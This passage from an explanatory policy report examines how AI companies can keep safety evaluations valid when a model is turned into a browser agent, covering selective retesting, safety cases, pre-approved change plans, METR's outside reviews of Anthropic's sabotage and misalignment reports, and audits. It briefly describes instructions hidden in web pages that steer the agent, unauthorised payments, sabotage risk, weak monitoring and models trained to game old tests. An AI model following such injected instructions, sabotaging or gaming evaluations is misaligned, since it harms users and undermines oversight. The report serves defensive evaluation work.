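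### Retesting what a change could affect

Repeating every test after every change would be slow and leave little time to improve the tests. A company can instead list what each earlier result depends on and repeat only the tests that depend on something the company has changed. For the browser agent, part of the list might look like this:

| Earlier test | What the result depends on | Decision |
|---|---|---|
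| Factual knowledge without tools | Weights | Reuse |
| Refusing harmful requests in conversation | Weights, standing instructions, visible tools | Repeat |
| Ability to carry out a cyberattack | Weights, tools, working time | Repeat with the browser |
| Filter for sexual content | The filter and its connection to the product | Check the connection, then reuse |
| Hidden instructions in web pages | Weights, tools, pages read, approval steps | Write a new test |

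The second row is easy to get wrong. The conversations look the same as before, so a product team might reuse the old results. But visible tools alone weakened refusals in the experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues.

A company can check its list of tests to skip by repeating a random sample of them. Suppose it considers 200 tests unaffected by a product change but is wrong about 10% of them. If it repeats 30 at random, the chance of including at least one mistake is about 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Someone other than the product team should draw up the list, because the product team has a launch date to meet.

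Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to think the model's risks have changed. The results help it decide whether to add safeguards or update its full report to regulators. The framework does not explain how to choose the tests, and the word "may" leaves OpenAI free to run none.

OpenAI can skip the EU Code's six-monthly report update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. A browser might not count as a change in "the model's capabilities", but OpenAI's rule on risky integrations could still require an update.

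Tests written for a new product find problems, as OpenAI's did for dots, but no comparable result shows how many problems a company misses when it repeats only selected tests.

### Safety cases that can lapse

A safety case sets out why test results make a product safe enough, which a list of tests does not do. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence and assumptions for each. For the browser agent, the main claim might be that it will not spend a user's money without permission. This could be supported by two smaller claims, that the model usually does not follow instructions hidden in web pages and that separate software requires the user's approval before every payment. If the company later lets users turn off the approval step, the second claim is no longer true and the company has to revise the case.

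OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already requires the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes could invalidate its reasons. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

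In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage and that the same reasoning covered future models within a stated scope. METR, an outside organization, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Opus 4.1 fell within that scope, partly on the basis of information that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report.

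Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes might not have carried over easily to a new product. METR thought that very expensive software around the model, such as a system that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might let it complete many hour-long programming tasks reliably. METR considered this impractical and too limited to create a sabotage risk. Still, an assumption about a model can fail because of the software around it, so a scope clause that mentions only models could miss the change.

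METR also wanted Anthropic to make clearer which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. Without knowing this, a company cannot tell which product changes require it to update its safety case.

Updating an argument can change its conclusion. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. The August rating came from a scheduled report, though, not an update prompted by a new product.

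People often complain that such documents pile up unread. OpenAI now has two overlapping frameworks, as well as reports to regulators and system cards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, with eight numbered claims in the misalignment section alone. Constantin observed that most news coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating, while the missing bioweapon filters, arguably the more serious disclosure, were in Section 4. For a new product, a company could publish only the claims that changed, with a sentence on why the others still hold. This would be quicker to write and make a disclosure like the missing filters harder to overlook.

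### Change plans approved in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem. A company whose software detects strokes on brain scans may want to retrain it whenever new scans become available, but a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

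Under FDA guidance, the plan has to describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the likely benefits and risks. It also sets pass marks for the tests. For example, a plan might require the stroke software to detect at least 92% of strokes and raise false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy scans, using scans that were not in its training data. The company could release a retrained version that scored 94% and 7%, but not one that scored 95% and 11%, which would detect more strokes but raise too many false alarms. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would need a new application, however good the results, because the device would have a new purpose.

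The EU's AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. If the provider planned a change at the time of the first assessment and documented it, the change does not count as a substantial modification.

A plan written for the chatbot would probably not cover the browser agent, which does something new. The company could write a separate plan for the agent that allows model updates as long as hidden instructions succeed in fewer than 1% of test attacks and the agent still asks the user before paying. The company would need to run about 300 test attacks without a single success to be 95% confident of meeting that limit. Giving the agent access to the user's email would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

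If such a plan allows each update to be one percentage point worse than the previous version, ten updates could make the product ten points worse, so the company should compare each version with the one it originally approved. It also needs new tests, because developers may train a model to do well on the old ones.

The method is harder to apply to general AI than to medicine, because a scan either shows a stroke or doesn't, whereas people can use a browser agent for almost anything. The FDA can also refuse a plan, while an AI company would usually approve its own. None of the three company safety frameworks compared earlier has an equivalent plan that an outsider approves, so the method remains a proposal for chatbots and agents.

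### Outside reviewers and auditors

An outside reviewer has no launch date to meet but may get very little information. In September 2026, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and 10 business days of API access. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

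The following month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. The three METR researchers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

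Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

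If a model is considered safe mainly because it cannot do serious damage, a product that gives it a browser, more time or more access weakens that argument. Good safeguards would carry over better, provided the company connected them to the new product.

METR got much more access when it reviewed another part of the same report. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it used a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

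The greater access did not let the public check the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of the same work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. For now, readers have to trust METR on much of the evidence, which is better than having to trust only Anthropic.

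Outside review has changed what companies publish. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant problems with Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic addressed many of them, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant problems, some of them new. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. These improvements to reports may also have led to safer products, but the reviews do not measure that.

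Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 that do not depend on a company's invitation, but they are too infrequent to check new products before launch. If a company released the browser agent a month after one audit, the next could be 11 months away.

Auditors also need specific claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor could confirm that a company had connected its filters to the browser agent, but would find it much harder to confirm that the agent's remaining risk was low.

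Some of the missing standards may come from California. OpenAI has supported two bills there: SB 813, on infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

### Launching the browser agent

The table lists what each method would require before the company could launch its browser agent, and any evidence that the method works.

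| Method | Before launch | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by default | Connect every existing filter, log and age check, or approve a dated exception | Serious gaps without it; no measured trial |
| Release gate | Get approval for the product, if the gate covers products as well as models | OpenAI's board committee formally requested two delays |
| Selective retesting | Repeat the affected tests, add attacks through web pages, and sample the skipped tests | Product-specific tests have found new problems |
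| Safety case | Find the assumptions that the browser breaks and revise those claims | Anthropic raised one risk rating in a scheduled update |
| Change plan | Review the browser as a new purpose, and set limits for later updates | In use for medical devices; only a proposal for chatbots and agents |
| Voluntary outside review | Give reviewers the working product, its logs and enough time | Reviews have changed published reports |
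| Illinois audit | Nothing specific to the launch | None until audits begin in 2028 |

Much of this work overlaps. The company can take many of the safety case's assumptions from its list of what each test depends on, and give the same list to the people who approve the release and to outside reviewers. If the browser agent later gains access to email, the company can update that list instead of starting four separate documents.

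The company could also launch in stages. It might first release a browser agent that can read pages but cannot sign in or make payments. This would prevent the most harmful mistakes while the company tests the remaining features. Users would wait longer for the most useful features, and the company would need to give each added permission its own review.
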